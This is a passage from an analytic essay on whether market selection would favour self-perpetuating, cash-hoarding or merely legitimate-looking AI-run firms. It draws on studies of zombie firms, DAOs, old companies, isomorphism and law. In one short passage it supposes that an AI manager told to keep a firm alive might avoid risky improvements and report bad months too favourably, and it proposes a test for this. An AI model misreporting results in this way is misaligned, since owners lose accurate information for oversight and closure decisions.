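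If owners can also invest in other people's firms, the outcome depends on which investors keep their wealth. Blume and Easley report that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, the investors with the most accurate beliefs survive among those who are equally patient, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose two investors each divide all their money every month between two assets, only one of which pays off that month. The first asset pays off 60 percent of the time. An investor who splits the money 60–40 gains about 2 percent a month on one who splits it equally, and after ten years will typically be 11 times as rich.

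When markets are incomplete, mistaken investors can survive. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, investors with accurate beliefs may save less, so their share of wealth shrinks. The optimists may then keep funding firms that don't maximize profit. Enthusiasm about AI could have this effect in the market for AI-run firms.

These markets are probably far from complete. A small AI-run bookkeeper can't easily insure against a supplier withdrawing its AI model or a month without new customers. If such insurance were cheap, the bookkeeper would need less cash of its own, and a large reserve would be less of an advantage.

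### Refounding, new entrants and takeovers

An owner can also protect a business by copying it. Suppose an owner with $24,000 can open one bookkeeping firm with all of it or three with $8,000 each. Assume that copying is free, each firm gains $1,000 a month on average, and the firms' bad months are independent. Each of the three smaller firms has a 37 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.37 cubed, or 5 percent, the same as for the single firm. But an average of 1.9 firms survive if the owner opens three, compared with 0.95 if the owner opens one. Where copying is cheap and customers are plentiful, selection may favor firms that spread their cash among copies over firms that keep it.

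Shared software could remove this advantage. If all three firms had the same good and bad months, they would survive or fail together, with a 37 percent chance that all of them would fail. Hoarding would then be the safer policy, even though copying would still produce more survivors on average.

New entrants refill a population with firms that pay out their earnings, but Dutta and Radner show that this only delays the point at which firms that keep their earnings outnumber them. Suppose 20 bookkeeping firms open each year with $8,000 each. Nineteen pay out everything above that amount, and one keeps all its earnings. The payout firms close so quickly that only about nine are open at any time. Each firm that keeps its earnings has a 63 percent chance of never failing, so the number of these firms keeps rising and overtakes the number of payout firms after about 14 years. If every firm starts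 with $24,000 and the payout firms pay out only what they hold above that, overtaking takes more than 200 years, which is too long to matter.

The model also leaves out competition for customers. If the surviving firms crowded the market until their average gain fell to $500 a month, a firm starting with $24,000 would have a 22 percent chance of failing instead of 5 percent. Crowding would therefore slow the increase in firms that keep their earnings, and could stop it.

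Investors can also punish hoarding directly by taking over a firm that has far more cash than it needs and paying the excess out. Dutta and Radner note that takeovers are expensive partly because a new owner may lose the existing managers' knowledge. The buyer of an AI-run firm could keep the software and change only its payout rule. Hoarding should therefore be easier to stop in AI-run firms than in human-run ones, as long as someone has the legal right to take control.

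The usual defense of profit maximization is strongest if the best firm can be copied instantly and without limit, because investors would then have no reason to fund anything else. Because they run on software, AI-run firms come closer to this than human-run firms ever have, but each copy still has to find its own customers. In Dutta and Radner's model, even a short delay in copying lets some other firms get funding and survive.

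### How strongly real markets select

*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson, tested what markets select for. Most earlier studies had measured a factory's productivity by its revenue, which mixes efficiency with the prices it can charge. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied American manufacturers of nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, for which they could separate quantities from prices. More efficient producers tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand each helped producers survive, so selection acted on profitability, of which efficiency was only one source.

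A firm can be profitable because its customers find it hard to leave. Suppose one AI-run bookkeeper spends $70 a month on each customer and charges $80, while another spends $85 but charges $100 because its contracts renew automatically. The second is less efficient but makes $15 a month per customer, compared with $10 for the first.

Selection can also be slow or favor the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competing organizations took a very long time to settle into a stable pattern. Weaker strategies often survived if they gained a large enough foothold early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck is occasionally extreme and tends to persist from one period to the next. The best results then come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

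Neither result comes from AI-run firms, so investigators would have to measure the strength of selection among them. They could divide the firms into five groups by profit, then compare how many in each group close and how fast the survivors grow over the following months. They should repeat the comparison for cash reserves among firms with similar profits. If closures depend much more on cash than on profit, survival rewards self-preservation.

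### When AI-run firms would drift toward retention and growth

Cash retention is most likely to spread among firms that make money on average but have large swings in income and can't easily borrow or insure against a bad month. For it to spread, owners must also leave surplus cash in the firm, and copies must keep their parents' payout settings. A reserve would lose most of its advantage if an owner automatically withdrew surplus cash every month, rescued every failing firm, or used each firm's earnings to open independent copies.

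Cash spent on growth no longer protects the firm. Suppose the bookkeeping firm spends $16,000 of its $24,000 on advertising and doubles its customers. Its average gain doubles to $2,000 a month, and if the new customers' payments vary independently of the old ones', the variance of that gain doubles too. With only $8,000 left, the firm's chance of failure rises from 5 to 37 percent. It needs eight months on average to earn back the $16,000, at which point its chance of failure returns to 5 percent.

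Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The firms that last may therefore not be the ones that dominate the market. AI-run firms would drift toward both retention and growth only if their investments earned back their cost quickly and their owners were patient enough to leave the proceeds in the firm.

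An owner of many AI-run firms could test the effect of retention by randomly setting the payout ceiling at $8,000 in half of them and $24,000 in the rest. With 20 bookkeeping firms in each group and no rescues, the model predicts that about 2 of the low-ceiling firms and 19 of the high-ceiling firms would still be open after a year, a difference that would be obvious even in a small experiment. If both groups survived equally well, something other than their own cash would be keeping them open.

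## Examining firms that persist without performing well or growing

Many firms stay open although they earn too little to satisfy an ordinary investor, and a few have lasted for centuries without becoming large. They bear on the worry about self-perpetuating firms because they show that a firm can survive without performing well or growing. Competition may therefore leave behind firms that are not good at anything, and the survivors may be hard to spot.

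### People who need a failing organization

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Meyer and Zucker explained performance and persistence separately. Performance is how well an organization achieves its goals, which for a company usually means profit for the owners. While a company prospers, its owners, managers, workers, suppliers and neighbors all want it to continue. When profits fall, the owners could put their money elsewhere, but if the company closes, a worker may find no other job nearby, a supplier may lose its biggest customer, and a town may lose its main taxpayer. If those who depend on the company have enough power, they can keep it going against the owners' interest.

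Managers depend on the organization too. *Are we a sector defined by our permanently failing organizations?* (Ragsdale, 2012) summarizes the theory that managers who need the paycheck gain power and use it to keep the organization alive at a low level. They avoid strategies that might raise profits or quality because those strategies might also cause outright failure. Ragsdale thinks arts nonprofits are especially prone to this, since they have no shareholders and their goals are hard to measure. But Traveling Jewish Theater, which could have survived by staging the same plays as everyone else, closed when it could no longer afford to keep artists at the center of the company.

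The Rath Packing Company of Waterloo, Iowa, was once one of the largest meatpackers in the United States. Its workers took majority ownership in 1980, giving up part of their pay to keep it open. By January 1985 it was bankrupt, and more than 100 workers filled the courtroom to hear proposals for saving what was left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ailing Rath Seeks Way to Salvage What's Left* (1985). One proposal was for workers to invest millions more to reopen the plant, while Rath's president wanted to sell another plant and continue as a regional packer with about 500 jobs in Waterloo. The company closed for good that year, so the workers had delayed its failure by about five years.

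Whether Rath was failing in those years depends on whose goals count. An outside investor would have wanted a return, but a worker-owner also received wages and might reasonably have accepted poor profits to keep a job. In this theory, permanent failure means failing to achieve the goals of owners who want profit.

The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* fits the theory less well. Its owner, Block Communications, reported losing more than $350 million on the newspaper over 20 years and planned to close it on May 3, 2026, after 240 years in business. In April a nonprofit that runs another newspaper agreed to buy it, according to the Local News Initiative's *Saving Legacy Newspapers* (2026). The people who rescued the newspaper valued it for something other than profit, but the owner itself had paid for the losses for most of those 20 years.

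Cases like these can't show how much dependents help an organization survive, because researchers notice failing organizations that someone is fighting to save. About 130 American newspapers closed in 2025, and many must have had loyal readers and staff. A fair test would compare organizations with similar losses but different numbers of dependents and check which closed first.

### The lowest profit an owner will accept

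An owner may also keep a poorly performing business open without any pressure from others. In *Survival of the fittest?*, Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997) asked why some firms survive while others with equal economic performance do not. They proposed that each firm has a threshold, the lowest performance at which its owner will carry on. For a new business, the threshold depends on what the owner could earn elsewhere, how much the owner enjoys running the business, and how difficult or expensive it would be to change occupation. Data on 1,547 American entrepreneurs supported the model.

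In a simplified form, with everything measured in dollars a month:

threshold = income available elsewhere − value of enjoying the work − cost of switching

Suppose two bookkeepers each make $3,000 a month from their own firms. Each values independence at $500 a month and would lose another $500 a month by switching to a job. The first could earn $5,000 as an employee, so the first firm's threshold is $4,000 and it closes. The second could earn only $3,500, so the second firm's threshold is $2,500 and it stays open. An investigator who looked only at profits would see two identical firms and might attribute their different outcomes to luck.

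In this model, skill can also shorten a firm's life. A capable owner tends to run a better business but also gets better job offers, and so may close a firm that a less capable owner would have kept open.

### How many firms can't pay their interest

Economists call a firm a zombie if it stays in business even though its profits do not cover the interest on its debts. The usual measure is the interest coverage ratio, which is earnings before interest and taxes divided by interest payments. A firm that earns $80,000 and owes $100,000 in interest has a ratio of 0.8.

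A low ratio alone would also classify promising young firms that have yet to make money as zombies. Banerjee and Hofmann (2021), in *Corporate Zombies*, therefore count a firm as a zombie only if, for two years, its ratio is below 1 and investors value its assets less highly than those of the median firm in its sector. Altman, Dai and Wang (2022), in *Global Zombies*, combine the ratio with models that predict default. The business school IMD reports only the ratio, which it calculates from income before depreciation.

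| | Firms covered | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Hofmann | Listed firms in 14 advanced economies | 4% in the late 1980s, 15% in 2017 |
| Altman and colleagues | Listed firms in the 20 largest economies | Above 7% at the end of 2020 |
| IMD | About 40,000 firms in 21 economies | About 33% in 2022 |

The samples and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. A third of firms failing to cover their interest does not mean that a third are beyond recovery.

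Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombie firms were smaller and less productive than other firms, invested less, and cut their assets and staff. Zombies made up 15 percent of listed firms in 2017 but held 6 or 7 percent of the assets. They therefore lasted without growing, partly by borrowing, selling shares and disposing of assets. The chance that a zombie would still be one a year later rose from about 70 percent in the late 1980s to 85 percent in 2017. If the chance is the same in every year a firm remains a zombie, this rise doubles the average time spent as one from about 3.3 years to 6.7.

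About a quarter of all zombie firms since the mid-1980s had left the market through bankruptcy or takeover, and about 60 percent had recovered at some point. Recovery was often temporary. In 2017, a recovered firm had a 17 percent chance of becoming a zombie again within a year, three times the chance for a firm that had never been one.

Lenders do the most to keep such firms in business. In Japan in the 1990s, weak banks kept lending to hopeless borrowers because writing off the loans would have pushed them toward their minimum capital limits. Banerjee and Hofmann also attribute part of the later increase in zombie firms to lower interest rates. Research summarized by Smith School of Business found that major bankruptcy reforms cut the time zombies stay in the market by 25 percent.

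Poor performance still makes a firm more likely to disappear. Five years after becoming zombies, firms were about 7 percentage points more likely than others to have left the market. Banks and low interest rates have weakened selection for performance among listed companies, but there is no sign in the data that they have reversed it.

The interest test would miss most existing AI-run businesses, because a firm with no debt has no interest to cover. An investigator could instead divide revenue from unrelated customers by the firm's total spending, including computing. By May the Stockholm café's ratio was about a third. Some of its spending was the cost of opening, so a ratio based on several months of later trading would be fairer.

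### Who would defend a failing AI-run firm

An AI-run firm with two employees would largely lack the support that kept Rath going. It could not fill a courtroom with its workers, and a town would lose little in wages if it closed. A company that rents out computing by the hour can usually find another customer, so it has little reason to rescue one that can't pay, unless the unpaid bill is already large.

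A bank that wants to avoid recording a loss can lend to the borrower again, whether a person or an AI system runs the firm. Customers would defend a firm they could not easily replace, as in the earlier example of a bookkeeper serving 3,000 shops. Owners may also keep paying for a business that brings them publicity or research data.

An AI manager has no paycheck to protect, but it often writes the reports that the owner uses to decide whether to close the firm. An instruction to keep the business running could make it avoid risky improvements and describe bad months too favorably, as a worried human manager might. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI-run firms. An investigator could compare an AI manager's reports with the firm's bank statements and check whether the reports overstate results more as the firm nears closure.

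Low running costs may matter more than any defender. An AI manager has no other job to go to, so the firm's threshold depends on what its owner could do with the money and attention it uses. The AI-run bookkeeper, for example, charges each shop $100 a month and spends $80 of it on computing. A human bookkeeper who kept the same $20 per shop and needed $3,000 a month to carry on would need 150 shops. The AI-run firm would need only three if its owner wanted $60 a month for supervising it.

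Idle cash raises the threshold because the owner could invest it elsewhere. If it could earn 5 percent a year, a firm holding $24,000 has to make another $100 a month to be worth keeping. Cash reserves protect a firm from bankruptcy, but they also give its owner a reason to close it. Rent and food raise the threshold too, so Mona's café would benefit much less from cheap software than an online bookkeeper would.

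A low threshold lets weak firms survive alongside strong ones. Suppose owners launch 100 firms a year, of which 20 make $500 a month and 80 make $60, and firms close only if they make less than the threshold. If the threshold is $200, the weaker firms close, and after five years the population consists of 100 firms that each make $500 a month. If it is $50, all 500 firms are still open, and four-fifths of them make only $60. Closures then no longer select for performance, although copying and growth still could, since few owners would copy a firm that makes $60 a month.

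### Organizations that cost nothing to keep

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) offer a rough test of what happens when an organization can stay in existence almost for free. A DAO's members hold tokens and vote on proposals, while programs on a blockchain hold the DAO's money and carry out the decisions. An unused DAO has no rent or wages to pay, and its programs remain on the blockchain.

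Most DAOs in the largest early survey were inactive. Rikken, Janssen and Kwee (2023), in *The ins and outs of decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs)*, followed 1,635 of them between December 2019 and March 2021, looking for proposals, transfers of money and changes in the number of token holders. Only 7.5 percent showed any activity in the last six months, and 17.9 percent in the whole 15 months.

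Many of these DAOs were probably never meant to last. About nine in ten came from Aragon, a platform that lets a user create a DAO by filling in a few settings, and some had names such as Gastest and Mobiletest. The figures therefore reflect how little it takes to create a DAO as much as how little it takes to keep one going.

A later study by the same researchers, *Governance impacts of blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations* (Rikken, Janssen and Kwee, 2023), partly avoids this problem by including only DAOs with enough past activity to measure twice, at least six months apart. Of these 220 DAOs, 90 (41 percent) had little or no activity between the two measurements, and the other 130 remained active. DAOs that gave some members more votes than others, or paid members to take part, were less likely to stay active.

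The first study also found that every DAO without voting activity had 20 or fewer token holders, and suggested that a DAO needs 20 to survive. But inactivity could equally be the reason these DAOs had so few holders, since a DAO attracts members when it is active.

*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) reached a very different result. It classed 14,335 of 16,427 DAOs, or 87 percent, as active because they had produced at least one proposal within a year, yet only 183 of them still had a working website. The study covered a different set of DAOs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but one proposal a year is clearly a lenient test. Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, used much stricter tests of voting and recent activity. Most of the 5,999 DAOs they started with failed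 these tests, and they had to assemble a separate sample of 50.

Having plenty of money did not guarantee activity either. DAOstack, which built software for creating decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), raised $30 million in 66 seconds and had ceased all activity by 2023, according to *The rise and fall of DAOstack*. Scroll DAO suspended its operations in January 2026 after its leader left (ForkLog, 2026). These organizations depended on people's attention, even though the name "DAO" describes them as autonomous.

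DAOs support the idea that organizations with almost no running costs can exist long after they stop doing anything, but they offer little evidence that such organizations will protect or enlarge themselves. Under the rule adopted earlier for recording deaths, a DAO that still holds money but will never make another decision counts as dead.

The comparison is limited because people controlled all 220 DAOs, and an AI manager might not lose interest as people do. An abandoned AI-run firm could keep issuing proposals and rewriting its website, and it would pass every test of activity used on DAOs. Investigators should therefore require payments from unrelated customers before counting an AI-run firm as active.

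### Firms more than 200 years old

In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries. Japan had 3,146 of them, or 56 percent, followed by Germany with 837, the Netherlands with 222 and France with 196.

Luck could account for many of these old firms. If every firm had a constant 4 percent chance of closing each year, about 285 in every million would reach the age of 200. At 3 percent, about 2,260 would. The count of old firms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many firms opened in the same period, and nobody has that number for most countries. Japan's share is hard to interpret for the same reason. Japanese business practices may help firms survive, but Japan may also have had more shops, inns and breweries in 1800 than other countries, or kept better records of them.

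Kongō Gumi, a temple builder in Osaka, was often called the oldest company in the world. It dates its founding to 578, when Prince Shōtoku brought a carpenter from Korea to build the Shitennō-ji temple. The carpenter's descendants ran the firm for about 40 generations. When no son was suitable, a son-in-law could take the family name and the job. In the 1980s the firm borrowed to invest in property, which then collapsed in value, and demand for temple building later fell. In January 2006 the construction group Takamatsu took over the business through a new subsidiary with the old name, and the original company went bankrupt a few months later.

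A company register would record the end of Kongō Gumi in 2006, but its carpenters kept working for the temples, and many lists of old companies still include it. Its age therefore depends on whether we count the legal company or the carpenters' work. The firm failed within about 20 years of speculating in property, but this does not establish that restraint had kept it alive until then. Demand for temples also fell, which might have hurt a firm that built only temples even more.

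### Two studies of long-lived companies

In 1983 planners at Royal Dutch Shell looked for companies that were older than Shell and still important in their industries, and examined 27 in detail. Arie de Geus, who worked on the project, described the results in *The Living Company* (1997). The companies financed themselves cautiously, noticed changes in the world around them, had a strong sense of identity and tolerated experiments at the margins of the business.

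The planners did not examine companies of the same age that had died, so they couldn't tell whether those companies had been equally cautious and tolerant. The survivors' later history is a better test than the original study. W. R. Grace went into bankruptcy in 2001 and Kodak in 2012, though both emerged and kept trading. Hudson's Bay Company, which dates from 1670, closed its last stores in 2025. Three well-known cases don't establish a failure rate, which would require following all 27 companies, but they do show that the traits did not guarantee survival.

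Christian Stadler's *The Four Principles of Enduring Success* (2007) added a comparison group, matching nine successful European companies, each at least a century old, with nine similar companies that had done less well. It paired Siemens with AEG, for example, and Shell with BP. The better performers made the most of what they already had before looking for something new, spread their risks among suppliers and customers, remembered their mistakes, and were cautious about major changes.

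But most of the weaker companies, including BP, were also old, large and still in business. Stadler's comparison may therefore explain why some old companies earned more than others, but not why they survived when most companies did not. The better performers did not all stay successful, either. Nokia, one of the nine, sold its phone business to Microsoft within seven years of the article.

### Checking each trait against the firms that died

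Writers on old firms often describe them as small, cautious with money, controlled by a family and devoted to a local trade. Old firms may well have these traits, but so did most of the firms that died. A trait helps only if it is more common among the survivors than among all the firms that started:

relative chance of lasting = share of old firms with the trait ÷ share of all firms founded with it

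A result above 1 means that firms with the trait lasted more often than the average firm.

The available figures don't show that small size helps firms survive. The Bank of Korea found that 89 percent of the firms more than a century old had fewer than 300 employees, but in most economies more than 99 percent of all firms are that small. Larger firms are therefore at least ten times as common among the old firms as among firms in general. This doesn't prove that large size helps firms survive either, because a firm that lasts a century has had a long time to grow. A fair comparison would need each firm's size at founding, which these figures don't include.

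The effect of family control on survival is hard to judge for a similar reason. Companies with many outside shareholders were rare in 1800, so nearly every firm that survives from that time began under family control. If, for example, 95 percent of the firms founded then were family firms and 80 percent of the survivors are, family firms' share of the survivors would be 0.84 times their share of foundings, and the other firms' share would be 4 times theirs. The other firms would then have been almost five times as likely to last, even though most survivors are family firms.

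Local trade has the same weakness as an explanation for survival, since most firms before the railways served people nearby. The line of business may matter more than the distance to the customer. Many of Japan's oldest firms run inns or make sake and sweets, which people have kept paying for over centuries. A candle maker could have been just as local and careful and still have lost its customers to gas and electric light.

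Cautious finance has the best support of these traits, because the earlier calculations independently showed that cash reserves lower the chance of running out of money. The old firms add little to this argument. A firm that has made money for two centuries has had time to pay off its debts, so its caution may be partly a result of its long life. To tell whether caution helped firms survive, researchers would need accounts from firms' early years, including those of firms that failed.

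Historians could make a better comparison by following every firm in an old tax roll or trade directory to its end.

### Whether long life favors growth or restraint

The evidence does not show that long life favors either growth or staying small. Among young firms, moderate growth goes with survival, as in the British bank records. Zombie firms shrink and often last for years, but they leave the market more often than other firms. Most very old firms are small, though the share is lower than among firms in general. Borrowing for a large bet can end a long-lived firm, as it may have done at Kongō Gumi, but growth and borrowing can each occur without the other.

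Even if restraint did prolong life, a researcher who looked only at how many old firms had stayed small could overlook the success of growing firms and conclude that staying small was the way to succeed. Suppose 1,000 restrained firms never grow and each have a 1 percent chance of closing each year. Another 1,000 firms start at the same size, grow by 3 percent a year and each have a 3 percent chance of closing each year. After a century, about 366 restrained firms and 48 growing ones are left, so 88 percent of the surviving firms have never grown. But the surviving growing firms are each about 19 times their original size, and together they serve 71 percent of the customers.

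AI-run firms could also combine the two. An owner could limit each bookkeeping firm to 40 client shops and open a copy in another town whenever one reached the limit. Each firm would stay small, like a Japanese inn, while the owner's share of the market kept growing. Investigators should add up the customers of all the firms that share an owner or a parent before describing a small, long-lived firm as restrained.

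## Measuring pressure to look legitimate and to resemble other organizations

A firm may also last because banks, regulators and customers consider it proper, regardless of how well it does its work. Legitimacy here means their approval, not the familiarity that a type of firm gains as it becomes more common. Firms that want approval tend to adopt the structures of other approved firms. If approval protects AI-run firms, selection will favor traits that banks, regulators and customers can see.

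### Three routes to similarity

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organizations in an established field become more alike even as each tries to improve itself. They described three causes of this similarity, or isomorphism. Coercive isomorphism comes from law and from organizations that others depend on, such as a bank that lends only to firms with audited accounts. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, because accountants who took the same courses bring the same idea of good practice to every employer.

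DiMaggio and Powell expected these pressures to vary with an organization's dependence on centralized resources, the vagueness of its goals, the uncertainty of its technology and the strength of its professions. AI-run firms have a clear goal, profit, which should weaken imitation. But many depend on the same few suppliers of AI models and payment services, which should strengthen coercive pressure.

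Similarity alone doesn't show that any of these pressures exist. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, a single founder's descendants took over most of the token-market populations, although the agents never saw one another and had no audience whose approval they needed. An investigator should therefore record when each firm adopted a feature and what happened just before. If AI-run bookkeepers appoint a complaints officer soon after their bank demands one, and bookkeepers that use other banks do not, the cause is probably coercion.

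### Structure for outsiders and work that proceeds differently

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why a structure that outsiders approve of may have little to do with the work. A personnel department or a safety program can spread because people see it as a sign of a properly run organization. Adopting it brings support and raises the organization's chance of survival, whether or not it improves the work.

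Following such rules closely can be inefficient, so organizations often let their daily work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also avoid close inspection and rely on confidence and good faith. A bookkeeping firm might publish a rule that a second reviewer checks every invoice, while in practice nobody checks the small ones. Decoupling can be harmless or even sensible, but it also lets a firm advertise a protection that customers don't have.

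Policy and practice can decouple in AI-run firms without anyone intending to mislead, as when Luna forgot its own lateness policy. The same gap could easily develop in a firm where one agent writes the policies and another handles customers.

AI also changes what outsiders can learn from a written policy. A human-run firm has to pay somebody to run a compliance office, so having one is at least evidence of some money and effort. An AI system can write forty pages of procedures in a few minutes for almost nothing. A careless firm can produce them as easily as a careful one, so they give a bank very little evidence that the firm is careful.

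### Whether approval helps organizations survive

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, used voluntary social service organizations in Toronto to test two explanations for the high death rate of young organizations: a lack of outside support and poor internal coordination. Organizations died less often if they had a listing in the community directory, a charitable registration number or a larger board at founding. Most internal changes made no difference, although a change of chief executive lowered the death rate.

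The results support the first explanation, but the effect of approval is hard to separate from the effect of the money it brings. A directory listing can bring clients to an organization, and a charitable registration number lets its donors claim tax relief. A bank account likewise shows that a bank has accepted an AI-run firm and lets the firm collect payments.

*Does Isomorphism Legitimate?* (Deephouse, 1996) found that banks with more typical strategies received more approval from regulators and the media, even after allowing for age, size and performance. It measured approval, so it does not show that typical banks lived longer. *An Examination of Differences Between Organizational Legitimacy and Organizational Reputation* (Deephouse and Carter, 2005) again found that resembling other banks increased a bank's legitimacy. Better financial results improved a bank's reputation but gave high-performing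 banks no additional legitimacy. A very profitable AI-run firm may therefore still have to look conventional to be accepted.

The most detailed evidence on survival comes from hospitals. *A Multidimensional Model of Organizational Legitimacy* (Ruef and Scott, 1998) followed 143 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area from 1945 to 1990. Sixty-five left the population: 40 dissolved, 11 became other kinds of organization such as nursing homes, 10 were acquired by other hospitals, and 4 merged as equals. Ruef and Scott recorded seven accreditations and memberships and condensed them into two scores. The technical score mainly reflected approval of medical training and surgery, and the managerial score mainly reflected membership of hospital associations and of Blue Cross, a health insurer.

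Each additional standard deviation of technical legitimacy halved a hospital's hazard of leaving. The top hospitals, such as Stanford's, scored more than two standard deviations above average, which gave them about five times an average hospital's chances of survival. For managerial legitimacy, the top hospitals had about twice the average chances. Larger hospitals also survived more often, but the effect of size was no longer statistically significant once Ruef and Scott controlled for legitimacy. The liability of smallness may therefore be partly a lack of legitimacy.

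Managerial approval seemed to become more valuable over time. An increase of one standard deviation cut the hazard by about 43 percent between 1945 and 1965, and by about 64 percent after 1983, when hospitals faced more pressure to control costs and form alliances. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

Ruef and Scott had no measure of patient outcomes or hospitals' finances, so they could not rule out that better hospitals were both more likely to win accreditation and more likely to survive. Blue Cross membership could also have helped hospitals survive by bringing in paying patients. But accreditors looked at structure and procedure far more often than at patient outcomes, so accreditation was probably a loose guide to quality. The weaker the link between accreditation and quality, the more the findings suggest that approval itself protected hospitals.

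*New Firm Survival* also found that legitimacy helped explain survival among 1,292 new American franchisors (companies that sell others the right to copy their business), even after accounting for economic factors. Baum and Oliver found that the benefit of ties to outside institutions depended partly on how legitimate those ties were. An AI-run bookkeeper would thus gain more from a well-known bank's endorsement than from a certificate nobody recognizes.

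Legitimacy can affect whether organizations survive without affecting how well they perform. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of local newspapers by Glenn Carroll and Yangchung Paul Huo, in which political turmoil influenced how many newspapers opened and failed but not their circulation. The sociologist Lynne Zucker suggested that when death rates rise late in a population's history, the cause may be lost legitimacy rather than crowding. The Dutch fur industry may be an example. Similarly, if one AI-run bookkeeper committed fraud and banks responded by closing the accounts of all the others, failures would rise sharply even though the number of competitors had not changed.

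### The cost of being like everyone else

Firms that conform also compete for the same customers. In *It's a question (and theory) of strategic balance* (Deephouse, 1999), data on commercial banks supported the idea that firms perform best at an intermediate level of similarity, where they look legitimate but still avoid some competition. *Strategic similarity and firm performance*, which repeated the analysis in 155 Chinese manufacturing industries, reports that later tests have been few and their results mixed.

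A firm may not need to compromise between looking conventional and standing out from rivals if the people who approve it and the people who buy from it look at different features. Suppose a conventional AI-run bookkeeper has a 90 percent chance of getting a bank account and would serve 30 shops, because many rivals offer the same service. An unusual one has a 50 percent chance of getting an account but would serve 60 shops. The conventional bookkeeper can expect 27 customers on average, and the unusual one 30. A bookkeeper with a conventional owner and contract that specialized in an unusual trade might have a 90 percent chance of serving 60 shops, and so expect 54.

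Ruef (2000), in *The Emergence of Organizational Forms*, studied 48 kinds of health care organization in the United States. A new kind was more likely to emerge where similar kinds were already common, until the area became crowded. Kidney dialysis, for example, moved out of hospitals into independent centers after Medicare, the federal health insurance program, extended its coverage in 1972, while trauma centers remained parts of hospitals.

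AI-run firms could follow either path. Andon Market resembles a trauma center because it depends on its parent company's legal standing. An independent AI-run bookkeeping firm will probably gain acceptance more easily as a bookkeeper than as a new kind of organization.

### What law requires of an AI-run firm

An AI system cannot own property, sign a binding contract or be sued. An AI-run firm therefore acts through a company or a human owner. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many American companies register, requires corporate directors to be human. An American company that applies for a federal tax number must normally name an individual who controls it. Banks generally have to identify such a person too.

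None of these rules requires the named person to make the decisions. A director can sign whatever the AI manager proposes without reading it, so the company's formal structure satisfies the law while the AI manager makes the decisions. The liable party may also have too little money to pay what it owes. If a bookkeeping company with $8,000 owes its customers $50,000 in refunds, limited liability normally protects its owners' other assets, and the customers recover at most 16 cents on the dollar.

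Recent changes in law pull in different directions:

- In March 2025 the U.S. Treasury exempted American companies from a duty to report who ultimately owns them, which makes hidden ownership easier.
- Since January 2026 California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves with the argument that it caused the harm autonomously.
- On December 9, 2026, new European Union rules will make software makers liable for certain harms from defective products without proof of negligence. The rules cover harms to individuals such as injury, so they would not help an online shop with a wrong tax return.

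A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. Copyright law may make AI-run firms easier to imitate. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright requires a human author, so rivals may be free to copy web pages that an AI manager wrote without human help.

Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, warns that autonomous organizations would undermine three assumptions of regulation: that authorities can identify whoever is responsible, hold them to account and act within a fixed jurisdiction. The warning fits an organization with anonymous owners that holds its money on a blockchain much better than it fits today's AI-run businesses, because Skyfall, Andon Labs and Anthropic are known companies with offices and bank accounts.

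### A company with no human members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing law might allow a company to exist without owners. Someone would form a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and adopt an operating agreement that committed the company to follow an AI system's decisions. That person would then transfer assets to the company and resign as its only member. Under a widely used model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override.

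The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in 2018, arguing that legislators did not write LLC statutes to give AI systems legal standing and that courts should not interpret them that way. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously and considered it dangerous, because companies controlled by algorithms could be useful to criminals and jurisdictions that compete for registration fees would have little incentive to ban them.

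Scherer's objection seems strong for a company that openly declares it has no members, since a judge could easily order it to dissolve. It is weaker for the ordinary case, in which a human member stays on the register but never intervenes. A court can address an order to that member, but the company's daily conduct may be no different from that of a company without members. Investigators measuring selection should therefore record whether a registered person exists and how often that person has changed or refused a decision.

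### Shared models instead of shared training

Many AI-run firms may come to resemble one another because they use the same AI model, much as accountants resemble one another because they had the same training. Buying a template from the same supplier would make the firms more alike. The comparison with accountants holds only partly, because accountants can object to each other's work and a professional body can expel them, while copies of a model share habits but don't supervise one another.

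To measure how much shared models and templates make firms alike, an investigator could randomly assign both to new bookkeeping firms, then give every firm the same unusual case, such as a customer who wants a refund for half-finished work. Suppose pairs of firms that share neither make the same decision 60 percent of the time. If sharing a template raises agreement to 65 percent and sharing a model raises it to 80 percent, sharing a model has the larger effect.

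Similarity that comes from sharing a model could also mislead the people who grant approval. In Deephouse's study, regulators looked more favorably on banks with typical strategies. If bank officers react the same way to AI-run firms, a hundred firms that share one faulty model may seem safer than a single firm that operates differently.

### Accountability and the appearance of accountability

Approval can favor firms that keep their promises or firms that are good at publishing them, depending on what outsiders check. Suppose 100 AI-run bookkeepers publish a policy of refunding overcharges and follow it, another 100 publish the policy and ignore it, and another 100 have no policy.

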